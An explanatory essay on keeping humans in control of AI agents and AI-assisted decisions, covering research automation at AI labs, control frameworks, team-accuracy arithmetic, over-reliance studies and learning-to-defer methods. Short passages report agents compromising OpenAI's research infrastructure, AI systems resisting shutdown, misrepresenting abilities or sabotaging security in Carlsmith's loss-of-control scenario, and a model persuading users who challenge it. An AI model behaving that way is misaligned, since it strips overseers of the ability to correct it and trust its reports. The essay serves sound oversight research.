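# Human-led AI improvement and AI-assisted decision-making: can people keep control while an AI does useful work?

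## What it means for humans to lead while an AI does the work

An arrangement is human-led when people choose the goals and make the final decisions, whoever does the work. Most organisations already run this way, with a director who sets the aim and approves the result while staff do nearly everything else. Now the worker is often an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Agents write software, run experiments and help the companies that make them build the next generation of AI. The people in charge want useful work from agents, and also want to be able to redirect or stop it. Researchers disagree about how far both are possible, and about whether an arrangement that works with today's agents would still work with agents that are better than their supervisors at almost everything.

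### One research project, step by step

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on its model Claude took on an open problem in AI safety: can a weak AI model reliably supervise a stronger one? (People may one day be in the weak model's position.) Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, gives the main numbers. The floor for the task was the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. What counted was how much of the gap a training method recovered:

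share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers worked for about a week and recovered roughly 23 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

People chose the goal and wrote the scoring rubric, but they didn't assign the individual experiments. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and passed their findings to other agents working in parallel, so the agents largely divided up the work as well as doing it. It is less clear who accepted the result, because in a sense that was determined by the score, under a rule that people had written. But the method then failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a lab that relied on the score alone would have believed the problem was nearly solved. Somebody still had to ask whether 97 percent meant anything outside the experiment, and asking that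 is a large part of having the final say.

Building a commercial model takes many more steps than this. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a taxonomy that splits the work of a frontier AI company into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It lists over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI used the six categories to sort its own agents' output in *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August the agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Their output had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. That small share is weaker evidence of human leadership than it seems, because a plan takes up few words whoever writes it, and one line can commit a team to a month of experiments. OpenAI's statement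 about people's role is more relevant: they still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### Doing the work and holding the final say

How much of the work people do does not determine whether they make the final decisions. An editor may write none of a newspaper and still decide what goes into it. By contrast, a warehouse worker whose software dictates every pick does all the lifting but has no say in it.

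Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and AI divide decisions in practice, using about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (the aim, the general approach and the test for being finished) and execution (details such as which files to edit and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude did more between check-ins when it made most of the planning decisions, taking about 16 actions per turn, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

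The percentages are rough, because a model did the classifying from transcripts and the company sells the product. The remaining 30 percent of planning still matters because planning includes deciding when a task is finished, so the agent has probably taken over some of the accepting as well. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a clearer split, in which people set the strategy and Claude executes the work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of newly merged code at Anthropic, while engineers directed and reviewed. The division of work is also shifting. Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports the share that Anthropic gave in September.

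An AI can do nearly all of the work while people keep the final say, so counting the lines written or hours worked can't show whether they have kept it. People also need to be able to use that authority. A reviewer who approves a change she can't understand, with forty more waiting, has only formal control.

### Control and benefit

From here on, control means people's ability to direct, correct and stop a system in practice, not only on paper. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had control only on paper. The aircraft carried an automatic flight system, MCAS, that its designers believed could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override.

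Limiting an AI means losing some of its benefit, which is the useful work it would do without limits. OpenAI has published a rare example of such a loss. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it confined its model Astra to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing for Astra-class training runs fell by 59 percent over the next week, but increased training on other models made up about 85 percent of the drop. The August restriction therefore had little effect on how many chips were in use. Its effect on useful work is harder to judge, because an hour of training on a weaker model may be worth much less than an hour on the best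 one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the alignment problem in terms of the same two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario. Benefits means getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which he defines as AI vastly better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task. In his view, the core problem is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety.

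Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or misrepresenting what it can do. Loss of control is the extreme case, where this happens on such a scale, and people have so little success correcting it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. This excludes power that people hand over voluntarily, so a company that knowingly lets an AI choose its research aims has not lost control in Carlsmith's sense, though it has given up some in the everyday sense. He warns that power handed over freely still makes later rogue behaviour more effective. For example, an AI that does most of a lab's security work is well placed to sabotage that security.

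But Carlsmith asks only for *access* to the *main* benefits, meaning that people are able to realise them, at least approximately. That allows slower or more expensive routes, such as AI tools that are not agents, or agents that run fast but are only somewhat better than people. Human-led arrangements are mostly routes of this kind. He calls Safety with Benefits "victory" and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. The extra time and resources that safety takes are often called the alignment tax. He doesn't require this tax to be zero, only low enough, given who else is competing, that no loss of control results.

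### A passenger asks the car to stop

Carlsmith's scheme separates catastrophe from everything else and is less informative about how much say people keep from day to day. *On Controllability of AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), makes a finer division. It distinguishes four kinds of control by how a smart self-driving car would respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

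Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of the highway, where the passenger may be killed. Under implicit control, the car still follows the command but with some common sense, stopping at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. This protects the passenger from a literal reading of her words, but she no longer chooses exactly when and where the car stops.

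Under aligned control, the software acts on a model of the passenger. When she orders the car to stop, it infers that she is probably looking for a restroom and drives on to the first rest stop. If the guess is right, no other type of control serves her better. If she has smelled smoke, the car still keeps going, because the software treats her order only as evidence about what she wants. Under delegated control, the car doesn't use orders at all. It stops at the gym because the software calculates that she could use a workout. It may be right about the workout, but she no longer gives instructions that she could correct.

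Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both". He argues against explicit control by pointing out that a machine cannot consistently follow the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but people rarely need to give one like that. His better argument is that people give contradictory and malevolent orders, so a perfectly obedient machine is only as safe as the person giving them. He also argues against delegated control, claiming that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours because one with the same values would not be very useful. This seems wrong, since a doctor can share all her patient's values and still be useful because she knows more medicine.

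He establishes only that nobody can guarantee both full safety and full control with complete certainty. He allows for an equilibrium in which people sacrifice some capability in return for some control, and writes that such a system could still be very beneficial at limited risk. (He also holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake, which is hard to reconcile with this.) The example also doesn't require one kind of control for the whole car. A designer could let the software interpret every request about the route and still fit a brake that works without interpretation. Similarly, a research team can let its agents choose the experiments and keep an off switch that works the same way as the brake.

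### The ladder of automation

Engineers had been sorting such arrangements for decades before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels between a human who does everything and a computer that does. In outline:

| Level | What the computer does | Place in human-led AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Outside: no AI involved |
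| 2 | Offers the full set of options | AI advises |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | AI advises |
| 4 | Suggests one | AI advises |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | AI acts after approval |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts | AI acts under a veto |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Only for steps whose outcome a human still accepts or rejects |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Outside |
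| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Outside |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Outside |

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. The agents in Anthropic's experiment ran their tests at about level 7, without approval for each one, while the choice of problem stayed at level 1. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it, as when an engineer spends the day reviewing code instead of writing it.

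Shneiderman has a deeper objection, which is that the ladder has only one dimension. Every step towards automation is therefore a step away from human control, and he thinks this has misled designers for decades (his own earlier work repeated the mistake). He puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because there is no time to ask anyone. Playing the piano involves low automation and high human control. A surgical robot is high on both, since the automation lets the surgeon make finer cuts than she could by hand. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both in complex and poorly understood tasks, and AI research is surely such a task. His examples are encouraging, but they are machines with no research plan of their own. A surgeon can see whether the robot cut where she meant it to. The two axes leave open whether a person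 can tell if an AI did what she intended when it understands the problem better than she does.

### Three roles, and the question they share

An AI can take three roles under human lead. It can advise, giving a recommendation or analysis to a person who then decides. It can assign tasks, breaking a goal into pieces and passing them to people or other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an agent that plans research and then creates other agents to search in parallel. It can also help improve AI, by writing training code or through co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together and people take part at every stage. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successors without human involvement, is not human-led.

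The roles differ in where human control is likely to wear thin, but the same question applies to all of them. Write B(c, k) for the useful work that an AI of capability k delivers when people keep an amount of control c, with c = 0 when nobody limits it. The share of the benefit that control costs is then

L(c, k) = 1 − B(c, k) / B(0, k)

If an agent would deliver 100 units of useful work a week without human checks and 80 with them, L is 0.2. How large is L for a given amount of control, and does it grow as k passes the capability of the people in control?

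L can be negative. When people catch mistakes that would have spoiled the work, the controlled system delivers more than the free one. Something like this appears to happen now at OpenAI, where over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. A more capable agent would need less of this help. The answer can also change because c falls. A rule that a person must approve every change gives real control while she can judge the changes and very little once she can't, so the same rule may give less control each year even if L stays the same.

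Shneiderman's framework suggests that good design can keep L low, or below zero, at high levels of automation. Yampolskiy depicts control falling as capability rises, and expects the human in any close human-machine union to become a bottleneck and then drop out. Neither measured the relationship he describes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, lists as unknown whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace with its acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rightly proposes separate measures of how much of the research AI performs and how well people oversee the agents.

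Meanwhile k is rising fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by the AI evaluation group METR. On her reading, Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That would mean AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI now does so much of it.

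## An AI that advises a human who decides

Some radiologists and loan officers already make AI-assisted decisions, accepting or overriding an AI's recommendations. The person formally has full control, since nothing happens without her agreement. But the quality of her decisions depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad, and simple arithmetic shows how hard that is.

### The arithmetic of a final say

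Suppose each case has one right answer. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the chance that the final decision is right when the AI is right, and g the chance that it is right when the AI is wrong. Then

team accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·g

A low f means that people override good advice, which is under-use. A low g usually means over-reliance, where people accept the AI's advice when it is wrong. (With more than two options, someone can also reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one.)

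Take an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, and a person who accepts 95 percent of its good advice and corrects 30 percent of its mistakes. The team's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, which is worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases she rescues 30 of the AI's 100 mistakes but spoils 45 of its 900 right answers. Here is the same person, with f still at 95 percent, working with weaker and stronger AIs:

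| AI accuracy (a) | Mistakes she corrects (g) | Team accuracy | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 75.5% | +5.5 points |
| 90% | 30% | 88.5% | −1.5 points |
| 99% | 30% | 94.35% | −4.65 points |
| 99% | 100% | 95.05% | −3.95 points |

In the last row she catches every mistake, and the team still reaches only about 95 percent. The AI makes so few mistakes that correcting all of them adds one point, while she loses almost five by overriding good advice. In general, the person improves on the AI only if she rescues more cases than she spoils:

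(1 − a)·g > a·(1 − f)

The person in the example breaks even when the AI is about 86 percent accurate. At 99 percent accuracy, someone who corrects 30 percent of the AI's mistakes breaks even only by overriding no more than about 1 in 330 pieces of good advice.

If a person keeps overriding an AI at the same rate as it improves, she gives up more of its benefit. When accuracy is the only benefit that counts, the share given up to keep control, L, rises from 1.7 percent with the 90 percent AI to 4.7 percent with the 99 percent AI. In practice her behavior would probably change. She may trust a better AI more, which raises f, and g may fall because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The easiest way for a team to match a very accurate AI is for the person to approve everything, but then her final say has no effect on the decisions.

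But all mistakes count equally toward accuracy. With the 99 percent AI, the person in the third row spoils 16.5 good recommendations for every mistake she corrects. Her review does far more harm than good if each case is a routine loan, but it is well worth having if a spoiled recommendation causes an hour's delay and an uncaught mistake destroys a company's records. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against human review of every small decision, but a much weaker one against a human veto over rare decisions that could go very badly. Such a veto may also be worth keeping because people are unsure what the AI is aiming at.

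### What happens when researchers measure the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone.

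The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain came from only 34 comparisons and was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation lets people and AI divide the work, with a person supplying the idea and an AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

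Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When humans were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One of the experiments shows this with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73 percent, on different tasks. People identifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 percent.

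The formula limits how these people could have responded to the AI's advice. The birdwatchers must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes, even if they accepted every correct recommendation. The review readers must have overridden at least 5 percent of the correct advice, even if they corrected none of the mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust advice about it. This is a problem for human-led AI, because a person usually wants advice most on the tasks where she is weakest.

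Most of those systems were older kinds of AI that didn't generate text. Two years later, the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. That shortfall looks larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Humans also audited the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

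Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis measured the AI alone. The others can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. The experiments also had to pass peer review, which takes time, so many of the models were probably well behind current ones. Better models would increase the shortfall unless people learned to override them less often or more wisely.

A person can override an AI wisely only if they know something the AI doesn't, or at least make different mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), an AAAI conference paper, reanalyses an earlier success in scalable oversight, the search for ways to check an AI more capable than its checker. The human evaluators had knowledge the models lacked, which probably contributed to the good results. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and g would shrink too.

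*Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports an MIT finding that people can also make worse decisions when they mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a blurry scan makes a tumour three times as likely as no tumour, and a doctor and an AI both read it that way. If the doctor counts the AI's agreement as new evidence, she multiplies three by three and gets odds of nine to one, or 90 percent. The correct probability is still 75 percent, because both readings come from the same scan.

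### Accepting too much

Over-reliance is easiest to measure when the AI is always wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI gave bad advice, and let everyone decline to answer. With AI advice available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 percent to 3 percent, and accuracy fell from 27 percent to 9 percent, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026).

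In effect the experiments measured g and found a value of about 0.09. Without the advice, the same kind of person would have been right three times as often. The questions were picked to make the AI's advice fail, so this doesn't mean that AI advice is harmful overall. But it does mean that someone's unaided skill is a poor guide to how many of the AI's mistakes she will catch. Paying people for accuracy and penalising errors helped. They sought advice less, followed it less and suspended judgment more often, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. This is a serious loss for someone with a final say, because people who admit they don't know often go on to ask a colleague or run another test.

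Many important research decisions have no answer key, so f and g aren't defined for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied decisions like this at Anthropic. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and then recommend a policy. Four steps of the analysis each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists, who didn't know about the coin flip, chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

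A coin flip had determined most of the analysis, though this wasn't over-reliance in the usual sense because nobody was wrong in these cases. More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The agent's lean on the final policy recommendation had a less certain effect. It moved people by 17 percentage points, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

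The specialists had the final say at every step. If an AI with a consistent preference advised hundreds of research teams, the teams might all move in the same direction, and each would sincerely report that it had decided for itself. To detect this, an organisation would need to vary the advice at random, as the experiment did, and see whether the decisions changed with it, because asking the teams whether they had made their own decisions wouldn't reveal the AI's influence.

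### Accepting too little

People also reject good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed a type of lung cancer from scans with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for an AI. Radiologists working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone. The same pattern appears in baggage screening and face matching.

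In-Mind attributes this partly to people underestimating AI even after seeing its accuracy figures and partly to a preference for human judgment, but mainly to people wanting to contribute. A person who is legally responsible for a decision feels that she isn't doing her job if she approves everything. Arguably she is right, because a reviewer who never overrides is not a check. She has to override occasionally, but she has little information about when to do it.

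### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a bargaining game to test how much of an AI's ability is left after people edit its suggestions. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. Each player held chips of different colours, which were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. On each turn one player proposed a swap, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A group's score was its total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Human groups without AI had scored 0.537 in an earlier study, and all-AI groups scored 0.595 in simulation.

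Every group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could edit or ignore. The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, so even in the delegate games they chose when to hand over a move.

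Afterwards, 44 percent said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach. Another 21 percent wanted no AI. The scores gave a different order:

| Mode | Would choose it again | Group score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after a correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The delegate probably did best, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

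Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". In the adviser games, players asked for help with only about 55 percent of their proposals, and they edited 29 percent of the proposals the AI suggested. Their edits more often made the trade smaller than larger. People who liked the adviser often said they liked staying in control, and nobody had told them that the AI was the better bargainer. Players also had little time to read advice, because they had 60 seconds for each proposal and the model took more than ten of them to respond, whereas the delegate could act without anyone reading its output.

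But the filter can't be the whole explanation. Accepted trades that began with AI help were about as common in the adviser games as in the delegate games, and they were worth almost the same (3.20 points of joint gain versus 3.29). The difference was clearer in trades that people proposed by hand, which were worth 2.68 points in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Perhaps the delegates' proposals encouraged everyone else to trade more ambitiously, or perhaps the best bargainers played by hand when using the AI meant handing over the whole move. Zhu and colleagues consider both explanations, but the experiment can't separate them.

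The delegate games are also weak evidence that people should stop choosing. Players delegated only about half of their proposals, and the score for those mixed groups works out at about 0.62, if anything higher than that of the groups with no humans. Small, even trades may also make sense outside the laboratory, where people have to deal with each other again. The experiment does support letting an AI make some moves without approval.

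### Do explanations help?

The most popular remedy for over-reliance is to have the AI explain its advice, so that people can spot bad reasoning. In most of the recent experiments, explanations made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, recruited 228 evaluators to screen 48 real proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a bare AI recommendation and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely than those without it to side with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejection. Both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Rationales increased agreement further but did not improve quality over bare recommendations.

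A newer version of the study has more negative findings. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Evaluators who read the rationales made fewer "productive overrides", meaning correct rejections of bad advice, and turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Using expert evaluators was only a partial safeguard. Boussioux said in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts scrutinised the advice more closely and then mostly agreed with it, so the AI saved no time.

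Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively an AI's explanations were written. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. A quarter saw only this prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style made no significant difference to participants' accuracy (p = 0.44), but explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

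The formula shows how more agreement can leave accuracy unchanged. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, a 3-point rise in f cancels a 7-point fall in g. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the same two changes raise the team's accuracy by 2.5 points. So explanations will tend to look more useful as AI improves, even if all they do is make people defer. This may be why the 2026 meta-analysis links explanations to larger gains over humans alone, while the 2024 one found no significant effect. A test of whether explanations help people keep control should report g separately.

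Explanations seem to have worked in some cases. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* describes field experiments by Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang at a Chinese microlender. When loan officers had a large set of data on each applicant but no AI advice, 10.6 percent of the loans they approved defaulted. The rate was 5.2 percent for the AI alone and 3.1 percent for officers who saw its advice with an explanation. Those officers also reduced a gender bias that came from the AI's use of online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness. A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, so these figures don't quite measure accuracy. But correcting this kind of bias is a reason to give a human the final say. With a smaller set of data, explained advice improved the default rate much less.

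Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much work it takes to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* discusses an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a text by reading the text or studying the AI's explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people just accepted the answer. An explanation that points to one line of code anyone can test is much more useful than a page of plausible argument.

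People may also choose not to examine an AI's reasoning. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes a study in which Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions. Participants avoided examining the AI's rationale if it caused moral discomfort. Questioning the AI directly isn't a reliable solution, because researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes found that a language model responded to challenges by trying to persuade the user.

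### Deciding first, and help that adapts

Another remedy is to make people reach their own view before they see the AI's. This should protect g, since a person can't copy an answer she hasn't seen. The coach in the bargaining game worked roughly this way, but players mostly stuck to their first decisions, whether the advice was good or bad. After reading the coach's comments, only 30.5 percent of players changed the offer they had drafted. When they were responding to someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96 percent of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite.

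According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, users typically abandon systems that make them think hard, except perhaps in high-stakes work. People who already like to reason also benefit most from being forced to think, so those most likely to accept bad advice may benefit least.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt an AI's help to the person deciding and the case. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. The system could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request or give no help. It learned from 142 earlier participants which option had led to the most correct answers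 in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined facts about the participant, such as skill and enjoyment of effortful thinking, with facts about the case.

A different subgroup of people using the adaptive system outperformed the AI alone in each of two tests. In the first, with 316 people, those who enjoy effortful thinking scored 75 percent with the system, compared with 59 percent without help and 71.4 percent for the AI alone. In the second, with 964 people, those who enjoy effortful thinking less scored 77 percent with the system, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone. In both tests, the adaptive system also led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation.

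The researchers told the system whether the AI was right, an advantage no real system would have. It learned to show the advice mostly when it was good and to withhold it when it was bad, which protects people from over-reliance without requiring them to catch the AI's mistakes. Since there were only two plans to choose from, a program with the same information could have scored 100 percent without a human by switching to the other plan whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, but this is easy to miss in the summary by Harvard's engineering school, which describes the system as responding to how confident the AI is. A real AI can be confident and wrong, and people most need protection from those mistakes.

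The same experiments tested whether adaptive help could teach people the task, so that they would get better at judging advice over time. It taught one subgroup in the first test and nobody in the second. In the second test, people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations. But they also followed the AI's mistakes more often, apparently because they thought about the explanations and found them convincing.

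In all of these remedies, the AI and the person both work on the whole decision. Dividing it between them is more promising, but researchers have tested this much less. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of human or AI alone was far from statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results than the others, compared both with humans alone and with the better of human or AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

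## An AI that assigns tasks to people and machines

An AI can decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person, instead of advising her on every case. For example, a content-moderation system can remove obvious violations and leave the remaining cases to human moderators. This spares the person from second-guessing the AI on cases where it is almost always right. But she no longer sees those cases, so her control depends on which cases the AI passes on.

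### The deferral rule

A deferral rule determines which cases go to the AI and which go to a human. The best rule compares the two on each case and sends it to the human when

expected loss of the AI > expected loss of the human + cost of the human's time

Mistakes and human reviews need to be measured in the same unit. Suppose a mistake counts as 1 and a review counts as 0.05. A case that the AI has a 20 percent chance of getting wrong should go to a person only if her chance of getting it wrong is below 15 percent.

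The AI should assign work based on a person's accuracy on each kind of case, so someone who is worse than the AI on average may still be the right choice for some tasks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that a person can even beat a statistically perfect model if she has information that the model lacks.

Older systems considered how well the model would do on a case, but not how well the human would do. In rejection learning, which dates from the 1950s, a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a fixed level. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that this matches the full rule when the human's expected loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true of people. They give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer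 even when its confidence is low.

Madras and colleagues tested their version, which they called learning to defer, on records of criminal defendants and of patients. They had no real human decisions, so they simulated the human with a second model that had some extra information. In one test they flipped 30 percent of the second model's answers about one group of people, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. Combining the two still gave the best results, but only when the first model had learned to defer more often on the group that the second model judged well.

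Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simpler way to learn the rule. Their method needs past cases with the right answer and the human's answer to each. The model gets one more output, "defer", alongside the possible answers, and training minimises

loss = −log p(right answer) − h · log p(defer)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an output, and h is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training always pushes the model towards the right answer, and it also pushes the model towards deferring if the human was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best model under this loss defers exactly when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's own best answer.

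Learning to answer and to defer at the same time also lets a limited model specialise. If the human is excellent on one group of cases, the model can sacrifice accuracy on that group to get better at the rest. But it may then be poor at the cases people handle, so an organisation that later removes the people can't count on the model to replace them.

Most later work has made the human in these models more realistic. Mozannar and Sontag modelled one expert with no limit on her caseload. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers methods that choose among several experts, while *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes others that learn from incomplete records of human answers, limit each expert's workload or count some mistakes as worse than others. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for asking a person depends on how busy the reviewers are, and the system gets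 feedback only on cases that people have reviewed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

A more basic limitation is that deferral picks a single decision-maker for each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case in which a model has a patient's vital signs and a doctor knows the patient's medical history. If the right answer depends on both kinds of information, letting the better decision-maker decide alone can be much less accurate than having the doctor give the history to the model. However, the doctor would then be supplying data instead of making a decision.

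### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. The AI gets 2 percent of the easy cases wrong and 25 percent of the hard ones. People get 10 percent of each kind wrong.

| Who decides | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Humans alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI takes easy cases, humans take hard ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |
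| Same, but the AI wrongly keeps 100 hard cases | 16 | 35 | 51 |

The proper split results in 36 errors, a little over half as many as the AI alone, and people review only 200 cases. People shouldn't take the easy cases even if reviewing them took no time, because they would make 80 errors where the AI makes 16. On the hard cases, the error rate is 0.25 for the AI and 0.10 for people, so sending those cases to people is worthwhile as long as the time for each review is valued at less than 0.15 of an error.

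In the last row, the AI is overconfident and keeps half of the hard cases. This removes half of the gain from the split. The people reviewing the other half would see nothing wrong, because their own error rate is still 10 percent and they have less to do.

People can check the AI's sorting by auditing a random sample of the cases it kept. If they recheck 45 of the 900 and recognise every error, they should find about two, compared with about one if the AI had sorted properly. That difference is too small for a single audit to be reliable. With the faulty AI, about 38 percent of such audits would find one error or none, and with a sound AI, about 23 percent would find two or more. Auditing ten batches would make the difference clearer (about 20 errors with the faulty AI, compared with 9 with a sound one), but by then the faulty AI would have kept 1,000 hard cases and made 150 avoidable errors.

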